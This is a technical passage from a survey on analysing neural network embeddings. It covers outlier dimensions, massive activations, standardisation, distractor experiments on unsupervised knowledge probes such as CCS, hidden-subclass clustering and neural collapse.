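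This test does not remove an outlier's effect on the other coordinates. Timkey and van Schijndel removed a coordinate by setting its gain and bias to zero, which happens after the division by s, so the large value had already helped to determine the scale of all the other coordinates. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* describes how an outlier dimension dominates the scale, so that a small relative error in its value disturbs every other coordinate at the next step.

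### Massive activations

Some of the largest values occur only at particular tokens. Timkey and van Schijndel found that outlier dimensions responded strongly to full stops and to the first position in the input. In layers 2 to 11 of GPT-2, the average cosine similarity between tokens in the first position was above 0.99, compared with 0.623 between tokens elsewhere.

*Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, by Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), studied these extreme values in larger models. They count an activation as massive if it exceeds 100 and is roughly 1,000 or more times the median. In LLaMA2-7B, the largest activation was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. Massive activations appeared in only two of the model's 4,096 coordinates, and only at the first token and at the first full stop or line break. LLaMA2-13B had them only at the first token, while Mixtral-8x7B also had them at other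 punctuation marks and at words such as "and" and "of".

A shared first vector can dominate a mean-pooled embedding, though less so in longer texts. Suppose the first token of every text has the value 1,000 in the same coordinate, and its other 4,095 coordinates are random with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The first tokens of two unrelated texts then have a cosine of about 1,000,000/(1,000,000 + 4,095), or 0.996. If we average each first token with 19 ordinary tokens, whose coordinates are all random in the same way, the large value falls to about 50 and the variance of the other coordinates to 1/20. The two unrelated texts still have a cosine of about 2,500/(2,500 + 205), or 0.92.

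When the large values occur only at the first token, the cosine for texts of n tokens is approximately 1,000²/(1,000² + 4,096n). It falls to 0.55 at 200 tokens and 0.11 at 2,000, so longer texts look less alike. An offset shared by all tokens makes longer texts look more alike.

Text length can also determine how k-means clusters these averages. In the example, the large coordinate is 100 in a 10-token text and 50 in a 20-token text. Two 10-token texts are about 29 apart and two 20-token texts are about 20 apart, but a 10-token text and a 20-token text are about 56 apart. With k = 2 and equal numbers of each length, k-means would separate the short texts from the long ones. Leaving out the first token before averaging solves the problem in this example, but in LLaMA2-7B or Mixtral the analyst would also have to leave out some punctuation marks and words.

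The network depends on massive activations even though they carry almost no information about the input. When Sun, Chen and colleagues set just four of them to zero in LLaMA2-7B, average accuracy on five question-answering and reasoning benchmarks fell from 68.95% to 36.75%. Setting the same four to their average values instead left accuracy at 68.94%. The activations therefore need to be large but don't need to vary, so they work like constants. Many later tokens also give most of their attention weight to the tokens with massive activations.

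Normalisation may explain part of this damage. In the example, RMSNorm without its gain multiplies the first token's vector by about 0.064, which turns the large value into 64 and shrinks the typical size of the other coordinates from 1 to 0.064. The next block then receives almost the same vector for every first token. If we set the large value to zero, the other coordinates stay near 1, about 16 times their size when the large value is present, and the next block receives random content instead of that shared vector. Timkey and van Schijndel's ablation could not have this effect, because it left the scale unchanged.

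### Where massive activations come from

Sun, Canziani and colleagues traced massive activations through Llama 2, Llama 3, Qwen2.5 and Qwen3. One or two early blocks add the extreme values, the residual stream carries them through the middle of the network, and a few late blocks add values of the opposite sign that cancel them. In Llama 2 7B, which has 64 steps if we count attention and MLP separately, the values appear at step 4 and disappear at step 62. These values alone would make the similarity between first tokens jump near the start and drop near the end when an analyst compares all layers.

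The huge values come from an MLP whose output in a few coordinates grows with the square of the input's component along one direction. Tokens that align with this direction receive huge values in all of these coordinates. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) likewise traces massive activations to a single layer and the weights of its RMSNorm and MLP. In *Massive Activation Gating Channel in Large Language Models*, Mao, Chen and colleagues (2026) narrow the trigger to a single coordinate of that MLP's input, whose position is fixed for a given model.

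Massive activations do not seem essential to language modelling. Sun, Canziani and colleagues suppressed them by changing the normalisation, without making the models worse at predicting text. They identify the pre-norm design as the reason that massive activations and concentrated attention occur together. However, massive activations are hard to remove by other means. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (2026) reports that when models with 160 and 290 million parameters had a separate, protected channel for their answer, the same kind of outlier formed again at the first token inside that channel. Analysts can therefore expect massive activations in most pre-norm language models.

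### Measurements in recent models

*Attention Mean Fields* reports that every transformer it examined had a handful of dimensions between 10 and 100 times as large as the median. But their effect on an analysis varies widely. According to *Model Internal Sleuthing* (2025), the largest activation was about 8,000 in Qwen2.5-1.5B but 30 to 40 in Llama-3-8B. In models with large activations in their middle layers, one or two directions explained 50 to 90% of the variance in those layers, while other models needed hundreds of directions. Large activations may also be why Holmström and colleagues could cover 98% of the variance in Qwen3-8B with two directions.

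The low value for Llama-3-8B seems to conflict with the findings of Sun, Canziani and colleagues, who list that model among those with massive activations. Different samples of tokens could explain this. Llama's tokenizer normally adds a start token before the text and Qwen's does not, so an analysis of words alone would miss the first token in Llama but could include it in Qwen.

Parupudi measured the share of variance in the largest coordinate for 19 encoders and tested how well 19 similarity measures matched the labels in seven data sets of sentence pairs. The next table lists some of the encoders.

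| Encoder | Share of variance in the largest coordinate | Average cosine of random pairs |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 41% | 0.996 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 15% | 0.57 |
| Mistral-7B | 3.2% | 0.47 |
| BERT | 1.5% | 0.55 |
| all-mpnet-base (trained for sentence similarity) | 0.3% | 0.02 |
| E5-large (trained for sentence similarity) | 0.2% | 0.70 |

On the nine encoders where this share was above 1%, cosine similarity had an average rank correlation of 0.324 with the labels, and comparing the rank order of the coordinates raised it by 0.053. Ranks are less sensitive to outliers because a huge value counts only as the highest rank. On the other ten encoders, the best alternative improved on cosine by only 0.001 on average. Euclidean distance did slightly worse than cosine on the first group, so switching to k-means, which uses Euclidean distance, would not avoid the problem.

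The average cosine of random pairs would have been a poor warning sign that cosine similarity was unreliable. It is higher in E5-large than in Qwen2.5-7B, yet cosine similarity works well in E5-large because no single coordinate dominates the differences between sentences. Across all 19 encoders, the share of variance in the largest coordinate correlated linearly with the improvement over cosine at 0.95, compared with 0.69 for the average cosine. GPT-2, an extreme case, accounts for part of this difference, and without it the 0.95 falls to 0.91.

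### Whether outlier dimensions carry information

Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023) argue in *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge* that deleting outlier dimensions can discard content. They fine-tuned eight language models on five tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a film review is positive. For each fine-tuned model, they took the coordinate with the highest variance and classified each input by whether its value on that coordinate was above or below a threshold.

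In GPT-2, this single coordinate averaged 79.7% accuracy, compared with 81.9% for the full model. It did much worse in BERT (69.4% against 83.6%) and RoBERTa (71.2% against 88.2%). Other outlier dimensions in BERT sometimes did better. On one task, the fifth largest was almost as accurate as the full model, although BERT had dozens of outlier dimensions to choose from.

These results do not refute Timkey and van Schijndel, who studied models before fine-tuning. Rudman and colleagues found that the same coordinates tended to remain outliers after fine-tuning, but training on the task may have encoded the answer in coordinates that were already large. Their classification test shows that deleting outlier dimensions from a fine-tuned model can remove the feature the analyst is looking for, but it does not show that those dimensions carried this information before fine-tuning.

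In *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*, Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) studied eight models that had not been fine-tuned on a particular task. In each model's last layer, they found between 4 and 38 coordinates with extreme values on at least half of all inputs. Setting these coordinates to zero reduced the accuracy of next-word prediction from 49.9% to 32.2% in Qwen-14B and from 49.2% to 41.8% in Llama-8B, but accuracy hardly changed in OPT-13B and Gemma-9B. Setting the same number of random coordinates to zero never changed accuracy by more than 0.1 percentage points.

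In five of the eight models, the outlier dimensions raised the scores of frequent words such as "the" and "in", almost regardless of context. When a rarer word was appropriate, the other dimensions outweighed them. The outlier dimensions are therefore important for prediction but carry little information about what distinguishes one context from another. Macocco and colleagues removed all the outlier dimensions together, while Timkey and van Schijndel removed one at a time from older models, which may explain why the effects on prediction were so different.

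### Standardisation and its limits

Standardisation reduces the influence of outlier dimensions without deleting them. Timkey and van Schijndel tested whether it also makes cosine similarity more meaningful. They averaged each word's embeddings over 200 to 500 sentences, then compared the cosine similarities of 4,577 word pairs with human ratings of similarity or relatedness. Standardisation improved agreement with the ratings in every layer of all four models except the early layers of BERT.

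Earlier work had found that the final layers of these models agreed poorly with human judgements of word similarity, which suggested that these layers no longer represented word meaning well. After standardisation, the later layers agreed with the judgements about as well as the middle layers, or better, so a few coordinates had caused most of the apparent decline, at least for word similarity.

Subtracting the mean alone helped in most cases but not in the final layers of GPT-2 and XLNet, where the outlier dimensions also vary greatly. Removing the seven directions of greatest variance generally worked but failed in the final layers of GPT-2 and RoBERTa. Parupudi found that removing ten such directions raised the average agreement between cosine similarity and the labels from 0.324 to 0.417 on the nine encoders with dominant coordinates. On the other ten encoders, removing them lowered agreement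 by 0.014 because those directions carried useful content.

Standardisation and searches for outlier dimensions both depend on the choice of axes, as the earlier example with four rotated points showed for standardisation. Suppose one of 4,096 coordinates has a variance of 10,000 and the others each have a variance of 1, so the large coordinate accounts for 71% of the total variance. If we rotate the space to spread the large direction evenly over all coordinates, each coordinate has a variance of about 3.4. No coordinate then looks like an outlier, and the large direction still accounts for 71% of the variance after standardisation.

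Rotating the residual stream of a transformer with RMSNorm need not change the network's output. Once the gains are folded into the following weights, RMSNorm scales each vector by an amount that depends only on its length, so we can reverse the rotation in the weight matrices. Trained networks tend to place their outliers on single coordinates, which is why standardisation usually works. Not every model is guaranteed to do this, so it is worth checking the directions of greatest variance as well as the individual coordinates.

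Massive activations cause a different difficulty. If the first token in each 128-token sequence has the value 1,000 in a coordinate where the other tokens have a variance of 1, the standard deviation of that coordinate is about 88. Standardisation then shrinks the variation among the other tokens to almost nothing but leaves the first token at about 11, so the coordinate does little more than mark the first position. Analysts should remove such tokens before calculating the means and standard deviations.

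*High-Dimensional Concentration and Retrieval Instability in Embedding Spaces* (2026) raises the concern that once standardisation removes the shared offset, cosines in high dimensions concentrate near zero and become hard to tell apart. For random vectors with 4,096 independent coordinates, the standard deviation of the cosine is 1/√4,096, or about 0.016, so a cosine of 0.1 would be far above chance even though it looks small. Cosines spread more widely when the embeddings' coordinates are correlated, so a value must be larger to stand out.

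### Stochastic LayerNorm as an alternative

Murphy proposes measuring how well a network can tell two embeddings apart, rather than the distance between them. The method changes each LayerNorm to normalise the vector, add random noise, normalise again, and then apply the gain and bias. Murphy fine-tunes the modified network to reproduce the original's predictions despite the noise. The analyst fixes a total budget of precision, and training determines each layer's share.

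Adding the noise turns each embedding into a cloud of possible vectors. Murphy measures the overlap of two clouds with the Bhattacharyya coefficient, which is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that do not overlap. No later computation on these vectors alone can reduce the overlap, so two inputs with a high overlap must have similar effects through that reading of the residual stream. High cosine similarity does not guarantee this. The coefficient also stays the same under any invertible linear map, so the arbitrary choice of gain does not affect it.

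However, the measure does not directly remove the influence of outlier dimensions. At a given layer, with the noise in earlier layers fixed, Murphy's formula for the overlap depends only on the amount of noise and the cosine between the two normalised vectors, so it ranks pairs exactly as cosine similarity would. Its advantage is that it relates the cosine to how precisely the layer reads its input, so the same cosine can mean a clear difference in one layer and a negligible one in another. Fine-tuning may also increase the angles between vectors that differ in important ways, but Murphy does not test this for outlier dimensions.

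Murphy tried the method on GPT-2 small and a small vision transformer. One example compared the later tokens of two sentences that differed only in the word "stranger" or "visitor". These tokens were clearly distinguishable early in the network with a generous budget, but remained similar until the last layers with a tighter one, so the depth at which a difference seems to emerge depends partly on the analyst's choice of budget. Low overlap shows that a distinction is available, but not that the network uses it. The method also requires substantial fine-tuning (about two billion tokens for GPT-2 small), and its results describe the fine-tuned network, which may differ from the original.

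## Experiments with features planted by the researchers

When a feature does not show up in a cluster analysis, either the network does not compute it or the method failed to detect it. Analysts usually cannot tell which, because they have no list of what the network computes. Researchers solve this problem by planting features. Some train a network on an artificial task whose features they chose, and confirm from its outputs that it computes all of them. Others add a known distractor to the inputs of an existing language model and check which feature an unsupervised method finds.

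### Two features with the same role

In the small network that Lampinen and colleagues trained, the easy feature explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one around 5%. This gap does not reflect a difference in importance to the task, because each feature had its own output and the network computed both outputs from the same layer with the same kind of linear rule.

The more variance a feature explains, the more it affects distances. For a yes-or-no feature whose two values are equally common, the mean squared distance between inputs with different values is (1 + R²)/(1 − R²) times the mean squared distance between inputs with the same value, where R² is the share of variance the feature explains. This ratio is 3 for a feature that explains 50% of the variance and about 1.1 for one that explains 5%. Inputs that differ in the hard feature are therefore, on average, barely further apart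 than inputs that have the same value for it.

Lampinen and colleagues confirmed that the network uses both features by shifting embeddings along each feature's direction. This flipped the network's answer about that feature for every input, and only extremely large shifts changed its answer about the other. Flipping the answer about the hard feature took a smaller shift. This fits the variance shares, since a tenfold difference in variance means the two groups of embeddings lie about 3.2 times (√10) closer together along the hard feature's direction.

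### Why simple and early features are more prominent

Part of the gap comes from the order in which the network learns the features. A linear probe could decode the easy feature with at least 98% accuracy even from the last hidden layer of an untrained network, and the network learned to output it almost immediately. The variance the easy feature explained kept growing long afterwards, especially while the network was improving fastest on the hard feature. In one network that the researchers examined unit by unit, the units that came to respond most to the hard feature were those that had responded most to the easy one. As these units learned the hard feature, their response to the easy feature also grew.

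To separate the effects of difficulty and learning order, Lampinen and colleagues trained some networks on the hard feature alone until they had learned it, then added the easy one. This narrowed the gap in how much variance the two features explained, but the easy feature still explained more. Training on the easy feature first made little difference, since networks learn it first anyway.

The rest of the gap arises because a network can compute a complex feature in several ways, and its intermediate results also account for some of the variance. For example, XOR is 1 when exactly one of two inputs X and Y is 1. A layer can compute it with two units, one active only when X is 1 and Y is 0, and the other only when X is 0 and Y is 1. The next layer then adds their outputs.

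| X, Y | XOR | Embedding |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| 1, 1 | 0 | (0, 0) |
| 1, 0 | 1 | (1, 0) |
| 0, 1 | 1 | (0, 1) |

This layer only prepares XOR, yet XOR explains just a third of its variance. The rest comes from the difference between the two inputs for which XOR is 1. k-means with k = 2 also misses XOR. Splitting the four points by XOR gives J = 1, while separating (1, 0) from the other three gives J = 0.67, so k-means favors the second split because its J is lower.

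Lampinen and colleagues allowed for this by measuring the total variance explained by all the patterns of the four inputs behind the hard feature. When the network had learned both features at the same time, these patterns still explained much less variance than the easy feature. When it had learned the hard feature first, this gap disappeared, and in some cases the patterns explained slightly more variance than the easy feature. The order of learning and the variety of possible representations together account for most of the gap. However, this correction requires knowing exactly which inputs matter for the feature, which analysts of ordinary networks rarely know.

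Rare features were also less prominent than common ones of the same difficulty. The researchers compared features present in 50% of the examples with features present in 10%, and networks learned all of them perfectly. They suggest that a common feature receives more updates during training, so the network learns it earlier. But some of the difference would appear even if the network represented both features equally strongly. If a feature shifts the embedding by a fixed vector δ whenever it is present, and it is present in a fraction p of the inputs, it adds p(1 − p)‖δ‖² to the variance, which is 0.25‖δ‖² for the common feature and 0.09‖δ‖² for the rare one. An analyst can remove this part of the difference by choosing inputs in which both features are equally common.

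A feature's prominence also depends on what else the network learns. When Lampinen and colleagues trained networks on four features at once, additional easy features reduced the variance that the harder ones explained, while additional hard features increased the variance that the easy ones explained.

### Other architectures and tasks

The gap between easy and hard features was larger in deeper multilayer perceptrons, while the width of the layers made little difference. Residual connections and a different activation function did not change the overall pattern. Most training algorithms also gave similar results. However, networks trained with the Adam optimiser and moderate dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, represented the hard feature slightly more strongly than the easy one, though only at the very end of training.

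The researchers then tested transformers in which an encoder reads the input and a decoder writes the answers one after another. They also tested two kinds of convolutional image network. The next table shows which features explained the most variance at two points in each network.

| Network and task | End of the encoder, or final pooling layer | Last layer before the output |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer, patterns in strings of letters | Patterns that involve more letters | Simpler patterns |
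| Transformer, nested brackets | Maximum depth of nesting | Type of the first bracket |
| Transformer, artificial English sentences | Sentence structure | Which nouns appear in certain roles |
| Plain convolutional network, one object per image | Colour | Colour, less strongly |
| ResNet, one object per image | Shape | Shape, less strongly |

In the first three rows, the most prominent feature changes between the two points, although the network has to report all the features at the end. The nouns may be prominent in the transformer's decoder only because each has many possible values, whereas features such as tense have only two. An analyst who clustered both layers might instead conclude that the transformer discards sentence structure once it has identified the nouns. Features that the decoder reported earlier also generally explained more variance.

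The last two rows show that simpler features are not always more prominent. Both image networks learned colour first and shape last, but shape was the most prominent feature in the ResNet. When the researchers added two irrelevant objects to each image and reduced the labels to two classes, colour and texture became more prominent than shape in the ResNet as well. It would therefore be difficult to predict which features will be prominent in an unfamiliar network, or to correct an analysis for the effect.

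### What standard analyses miss

Many analysts keep only the first few principal components of a layer's embeddings. When Lampinen and colleagues kept two components and passed the result to the output layer, the network's accuracy was still perfect on the easy feature, but it stayed at chance on the hard one until they kept at least four. In networks trained with one easy feature, the hard feature appeared in the third component, and each additional easy feature moved it one component later. With four easy features, it appeared only in the sixth, so a plot of the first two components would not have shown it.

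t-SNE did better. With a single easy feature, its map clearly separated the values of the hard feature too, because t-SNE depends on near neighbours. With four easy features, however, the map showed many clean clusters, and a reader would have struggled to notice the hard feature without labels. A realistic network computes far more than five features.

Similarity comparisons between networks are even more sensitive to prominence. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) lists the distances between all pairs of inputs in each network and correlates the two lists. In their 2025 follow-up, Lampinen and colleagues compared a network trained on both features with networks trained on only one. The network trained on both looked very similar to those that computed only the easy feature and very different from those that computed only the hard one. This happens because when the features lie along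 perpendicular directions, differing in the easy feature changes the squared distance ten times as much as differing in the hard one. Correlation depends on the squares of these changes, so the easy feature contributes about 100 times as much to the variation in the list. Cosine distance gave similar results to Euclidean distance.

### What the authors conclude

Lampinen and colleagues found that the prominent features in their networks were real and that the networks depended on them, so they do not conclude that analysing embeddings is useless. They warn that an analyst may find some of the features that matter and wrongly assume that there are no others. They compare this to a "streetlight effect", in which a research field studies the features that are easiest to detect.

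These differences in variance have real consequences. A smaller perturbation can disrupt a less prominent feature. Prominence also affects later learning. The researchers trained new classifiers on the embeddings, with the easy and hard features predicting the label equally well, and the classifiers relied more on the easy feature when both were highly predictive. Lampinen and colleagues therefore have some sympathy with the objection that the differences are not a bias. They reply that inferences about what the network encodes are biased either way, because common methods treat variance as a measure of importance.

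Interventions can confirm that a feature matters, but analysts usually choose which features to test by using clustering, PCA or regression, which may miss faint ones. The 2025 follow-up therefore recommends starting from a thorough description of the network's behaviour. If the features found so far cannot account for some of that behaviour, the analysis has missed something. In the two-feature network, this check would immediately show that the two visible clusters do not explain one of the outputs.

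As an extreme case, Lampinen and colleagues point to homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data. Every intermediate result contains the information the calculation needs but is designed to be unreadable without the key. A system can therefore compute a feature without representing it in any accessible form. They add that such calculations are too slow for many practical uses, which may be one reason networks learn more readable representations.

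The networks in these experiments were small, the tasks were artificial, and the features were independent. In real data, features are correlated, so a faint feature may be detectable through a prominent one. All the planted features were also equally important by design, so the experiments cannot show how closely prominence matches importance in ordinary networks. According to Lampinen and colleagues, a 2024 study by Fel and others found broadly compatible patterns in ResNets trained on ImageNet, where simpler features tended to be learned earlier and to matter more to the network's decisions, although complex features also played a part. Prominence may therefore be a better guide to importance in such networks than the planted features suggest.

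### Distractors planted in prompts

Experiments on language models have tested whether unsupervised methods can find out what a model represents as true. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) proposed doing this with contrast pairs. The analyst writes two versions of a question such as "Are cats mammals?", one ending in "Yes" and one in "No", and records the model's embedding of the last token in each. Standardising the "Yes" and "No" embeddings separately removes most of the difference due to the words themselves. One version of each pair is true and the other false, so the remaining difference should point one way when "Yes" is correct and the opposite way when "No" is correct. Clustering these differences into two groups should then separate the questions by their answers.

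The paper's main method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), trains a linear probe without labels. If p⁺ and p⁻ are the probabilities that the probe assigns to the two versions, CCS minimises the sum over all pairs of

(p⁺ − (1 − p⁻))² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term requires the probabilities of a statement and its opposite to add up to 1, and the second discourages the probe from outputting 0.5 for everything. The paper reported high accuracy for this method and for clustering, and described truth as a salient feature of the embeddings.

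Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* that a probe can satisfy CCS's objective by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether they mention an animal, instead of truth. A probe that gives p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for questions with the property, and the reverse for the others, achieves a perfect score of zero. The proof does not show that a linear probe can always represent such a property or that training would find it, so the researchers also ran experiments.

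Researchers tested CCS, PCA and k-means on contrast pairs made from film reviews, where the correct answer was the review's sentiment, positive or negative. PCA split the differences between paired activations at zero along the first principal component, and k-means used two clusters. The researchers then added "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the rest. In Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters, all three methods recovered sentiment well from the unmodified prompts, but with the added words their accuracy on sentiment fell to 50%, which is chance. PCA and k-means instead separated "Banana" from "Shed" with high accuracy, as did many of the CCS probes, some perfectly. The feature a CCS probe found depended on its random starting weights.

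A more realistic distractor had a similar effect. The researchers inserted the opinion of a character called Alice about whether a review was positive or negative, which they chose at random. All three methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. A supervised classifier (logistic regression) worked well in all the experiments, so the sentiment was still decodable, just less prominent than the distractor.

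A distractor can affect the difference between two embeddings even when both prompts contain it. A direction that records only Alice's opinion would cancel out, but another direction might have the value 1 when the final word matches her opinion and −1 when it does not. If Alice thinks the review is positive, the prompt ending in "positive" has the value 1 and the other has −1, so the difference is 2. If she thinks it is negative, the difference is −2. Clustering the differences then recovers her opinion. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that their results may reflect such matching of words, not a representation of what Alice believes. *Cluster-Norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (Laurito, Maiya and colleagues, 2024) describes the same mechanism more generally and applies it to the random words.

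The distractors did not always mislead the methods. When the task was to identify a text's topic, PCA and k-means still found the correct answers in Chinchilla, because the answer explained more variance than the random words. The random words had less effect in T5-FLAN-XXL, a model trained to follow instructions, and Alice had to repeat her opinion several times before the methods clearly tracked it. In the related model T5-11B, logistic regression could solve the topic task but the unsupervised methods performed at about chance, probably because the answer was too weakly represented for them to find.

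Farquhar and colleagues also tried a subtler distractor, in which earlier examples in the prompt showed Alice always giving the wrong answer when a text was about a company. Almost half of the CCS probes on Chinchilla predicted her wrong answers for such texts, but PCA and k-means were still mostly correct. Laurito and colleagues could not reproduce the effect on CCS in three other models, so the evidence for it is weaker than for the effects of the random words and the explicit opinions.

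### Tests on later models

Laurito and colleagues reproduced the random-word result in Mistral-7B. Accuracy at identifying sentiment was 0.53 for CCS, 0.51 for PCA and 0.94 for logistic regression. To remove the effect of the random words, they averaged the two embeddings in each contrast pair, clustered the averages, and standardised the embeddings separately within each cluster. Every pair contains one true and one false version, so truth largely cancels out in the average, but a word that appears in both versions does not. The clusters therefore reflected the random words rather than the answers. Standardising within them raised accuracy to 0.77 for CCS and 0.81 for PCA. The method works when the unwanted feature is prominent enough to form clusters, and the analyst does not need to know in advance what it is.

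In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026), Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues tested CCS, PCA and several prompting methods on Llama 3.1 8B (2024). The model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a maths problem. The researchers changed one of the two at random by saying that a character agreed with it, adding punctuation marks, or rewriting it in another tense. The character's agreement was the most salient to the model, followed by punctuation and then tense, and performance degraded for the most salient distractors. Whether a distractor misleads an unsupervised method therefore depends on how strongly the model represents it, so an extreme example such as "Banana" and "Shed" may overstate the danger from minor differences in wording.

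Planted features can also be too weak to find. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which the "better" of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. The method searched for a consistent set of labels that a 70-billion-parameter Llama model could easily predict from one another. It did no better than guessing, because the model does not associate the sun with the quality of a poem. This method uses the model's predictions instead of distances between embeddings, but it has the same difficulty, because the unlabelled data does not indicate which feature the researcher has in mind.

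Canavan and colleagues also used data with competing features that they had not planted. One set consisted of political statements, each with a label for its truth and an unrelated label for its political leaning. Most methods identified the leaning well and the truth poorly, even when the prompt was about truth. Some of this difference may arise because a model of this size lacks the facts needed to classify many of the statements as true or false. In a set of online comments, toxicity similarly dominated other features, such as sexual explicitness. Ordinary text can therefore contain features that hide the one an analyst is looking for.

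## Experiments that vary the architecture, the labels and the random seed

Planting a feature requires an artificial task or an altered prompt. In *Probing clustering in neural network representations*, Nguyen and Kornblith (2023) instead used ordinary photographs and hid some of the labels. They trained image networks to recognise broad categories, then tested whether clustering the embeddings recovered the narrower categories within them. Analysts use clustering in practice to find such unlabelled subgroups. For example, researchers who ran k-means on chest X-ray embeddings found that many images labelled as showing a collapsed lung came from patients who already had a chest drain. The drain is the treatment for a collapsed lung, so a network that only detects it is no use for diagnosis.

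### Recovering hidden subclasses

The photographs came from BREEDS, a hierarchy of ImageNet classes in which two classes share a parent only if they have visual features in common. Nguyen and Kornblith used three data sets, entity-13, living-17 and nonliving-26, each with over 60,000 images. The number in each name is the number of superclasses, such as "bear" or "boat", and each superclass contains four subclasses. Training used only the superclass labels.

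For each layer, the researchers extracted the embeddings of validation images, scaled them to length 1, and clustered the images of each superclass separately. They used Ward clustering, which starts with every image in its own cluster and repeatedly merges the two clusters A and B for which this quantity is smallest:

n_A n_B ‖μ_A − μ_B‖² / (n_A + n_B)

Here n is the number of images in a cluster and μ is their mean. The quantity is how much the merger increases J, so Ward clustering has the same objective as k-means but doesn't use random starting centres. It therefore also favours prominent features. The researchers stopped at four clusters per superclass or at a multiple of four, up to 40, because a subclass may contain several groups. They scored the clusters by purity and AMI, which showed very similar trends.

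Subclasses in a natural hierarchy were hard to recover. In a pilot test on the last hidden layer of VGG-16, an older convolutional network, Ward clustering and k-means both had a purity of 0.368 on entity-13. Randomly sorting a superclass's 200 images (50 ImageNet validation images from each of four classes) into four equal clusters would give a purity of about 0.31.

### Depth and normalisation

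The clusters generally matched the subclasses better in deeper layers. Nguyen and Kornblith also trained a linear probe on each layer to predict the subclass. In ResNet-50, the probe's accuracy rose almost steadily with depth, while purity and AMI went up and down, even between layers of the same block. Unlike Ward clustering, a probe can compensate when the scale of a direction changes from one layer to the next, which may explain the difference. In most layers, AMI also fluctuated throughout training, so its exact pattern across layers depends partly on when training stopped.

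The best layer depended on the architecture. AMI peaked at the end of ResNet-50 but at the first of the three fully connected layers in VGG-16. Comparing the last hidden layers of the two networks would therefore mean comparing ResNet-50's best layer with a weaker layer of VGG-16.

VGG-16 has no normalisation layers, so the researchers added batch normalisation after every convolutional and fully connected layer. Batch normalisation subtracts each unit's mean over a batch of images, divides by its standard deviation, and applies a learned gain and bias. The clusters improved in the intermediate layers and AMI peaked at an earlier layer, but its highest value, averaged over three training runs, stayed the same. LayerNorm had a smaller effect.

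Nguyen and Kornblith call this pattern "somewhat perplexing". One possible explanation is that batch normalisation stops a few high-variance units from dominating the distances, as standardising the embeddings would. Standardising the plain VGG-16's embeddings before clustering would test this.

### Shuffled superclasses

Nguyen and Kornblith then assigned the 52 subclasses of entity-13 to the 13 superclasses at random, so that one superclass might contain a bird, a chair and a lorry. This greatly increased AMI in both VGG-16 and ResNet-50, most of all near the end of the network. Shuffling the subclasses of living-17 had the same effect. They suggest that a network can recognise a natural superclass by features that its subclasses share, but has to learn separate features for each subclass when the grouping is arbitrary.

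However, shuffling the superclasses changes the groups being clustered as well as the network. A bird and a chair are easier to separate than two birds, whatever the network has learned. Using the network trained on shuffled superclasses to cluster the natural ones would isolate the effect of training.

Yang, Steinhardt and Hu (*Are Neurons Actually Collapsed?*, 2023) found a similar contrast in CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs with 100 classes in 20 official superclasses. They trained a ResNet-18 on the superclasses and plotted its last hidden layer with t-SNE. Bicycles and motorcycles were mixed together, but both were separate from buses, pickup trucks and trains. When they trained on random superclasses instead, the classes were much better separated.

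### Finer structure after neural collapse

Long training might be expected to erase hidden subclasses completely. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, described what happens when training continues after a network classifies every training image correctly. The last hidden layer approaches a state called neural collapse, which has four properties:

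- NC1: the embeddings of each class gather at the class mean.
- NC2: after centring, the class means have equal lengths and equal angles between them.
- NC3: the output layer's weights line up with the class means.
- NC4: the network assigns each image to the class with the nearest mean.

A simple measure of the first property is the ratio of the variance within classes to the variance between them. If this ratio is r, the labels explain 1/(1 + r) of the total variance. At r = 0.01, they explain 99%, leaving 1% for everything else the layer contains. *A Closed Form Depth-Width Law for Neural Collapse in Deep Linear Networks* (2026) notes that the ratio also falls from layer to layer in trained networks.

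The small remainder can still have a clear structure. Suppose two superclasses have means 100 apart, and each contains two subclasses whose means are 1 apart in a perpendicular direction. The images have a variance of 0.01 around each subclass mean. The difference between subclasses then explains 0.01% of the total variance but 96% of the variance within a superclass. K-means with k = 2 finds the superclasses when run on all the images, and the subclasses when run on each superclass separately. Shrinking all the differences within a superclass by the same factor would not change its clusters.

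Yang, Steinhardt and Hu showed that such structure exists in trained networks. They merged the ten classes of CIFAR-10 into five pairs, such as "airplane and dog", trained a ResNet-18 on the pairs, and confirmed that the embeddings collapsed into five clusters. They then made a t-SNE map of each pair's embeddings, split it in two with k-means, and trained a linear probe to predict the resulting clusters. The probe sorted test images into the original ten classes with over 93% accuracy, about as well as a ResNet-18 trained on all ten labels. This accuracy on test images confirms that the clusters were not an artifact of t-SNE, which can exaggerate separation. The subclasses remained visible even after 1,000 passes through the training data.

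Yang, Steinhardt and Hu found the finer structure in ResNet and DenseNet but not in VGG, and its strength depended on the learning rate and the penalty on large weights. The pairs were also arbitrary, and the BREEDS experiments showed that arbitrary pairs make recovery easier.

Collapse may also be less complete in practice than its definition suggests. *Neural Collapse by Design* (2026) notes that standard training does not enforce it. Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022), in *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, found that it does not hold for test images, although Yang, Steinhardt and Hu cite a study that found the opposite. Nguyen and Kornblith clustered validation images, so their results do not depend on how far the training images collapsed.

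Some training methods avoid collapse altogether. *BioCLIP 2* (2025) describes a model trained to match pictures of organisms with their taxonomic names. Variation within a species remained in directions perpendicular to the differences between species, so an analyst who kept only the directions that separate species would lose that variation.

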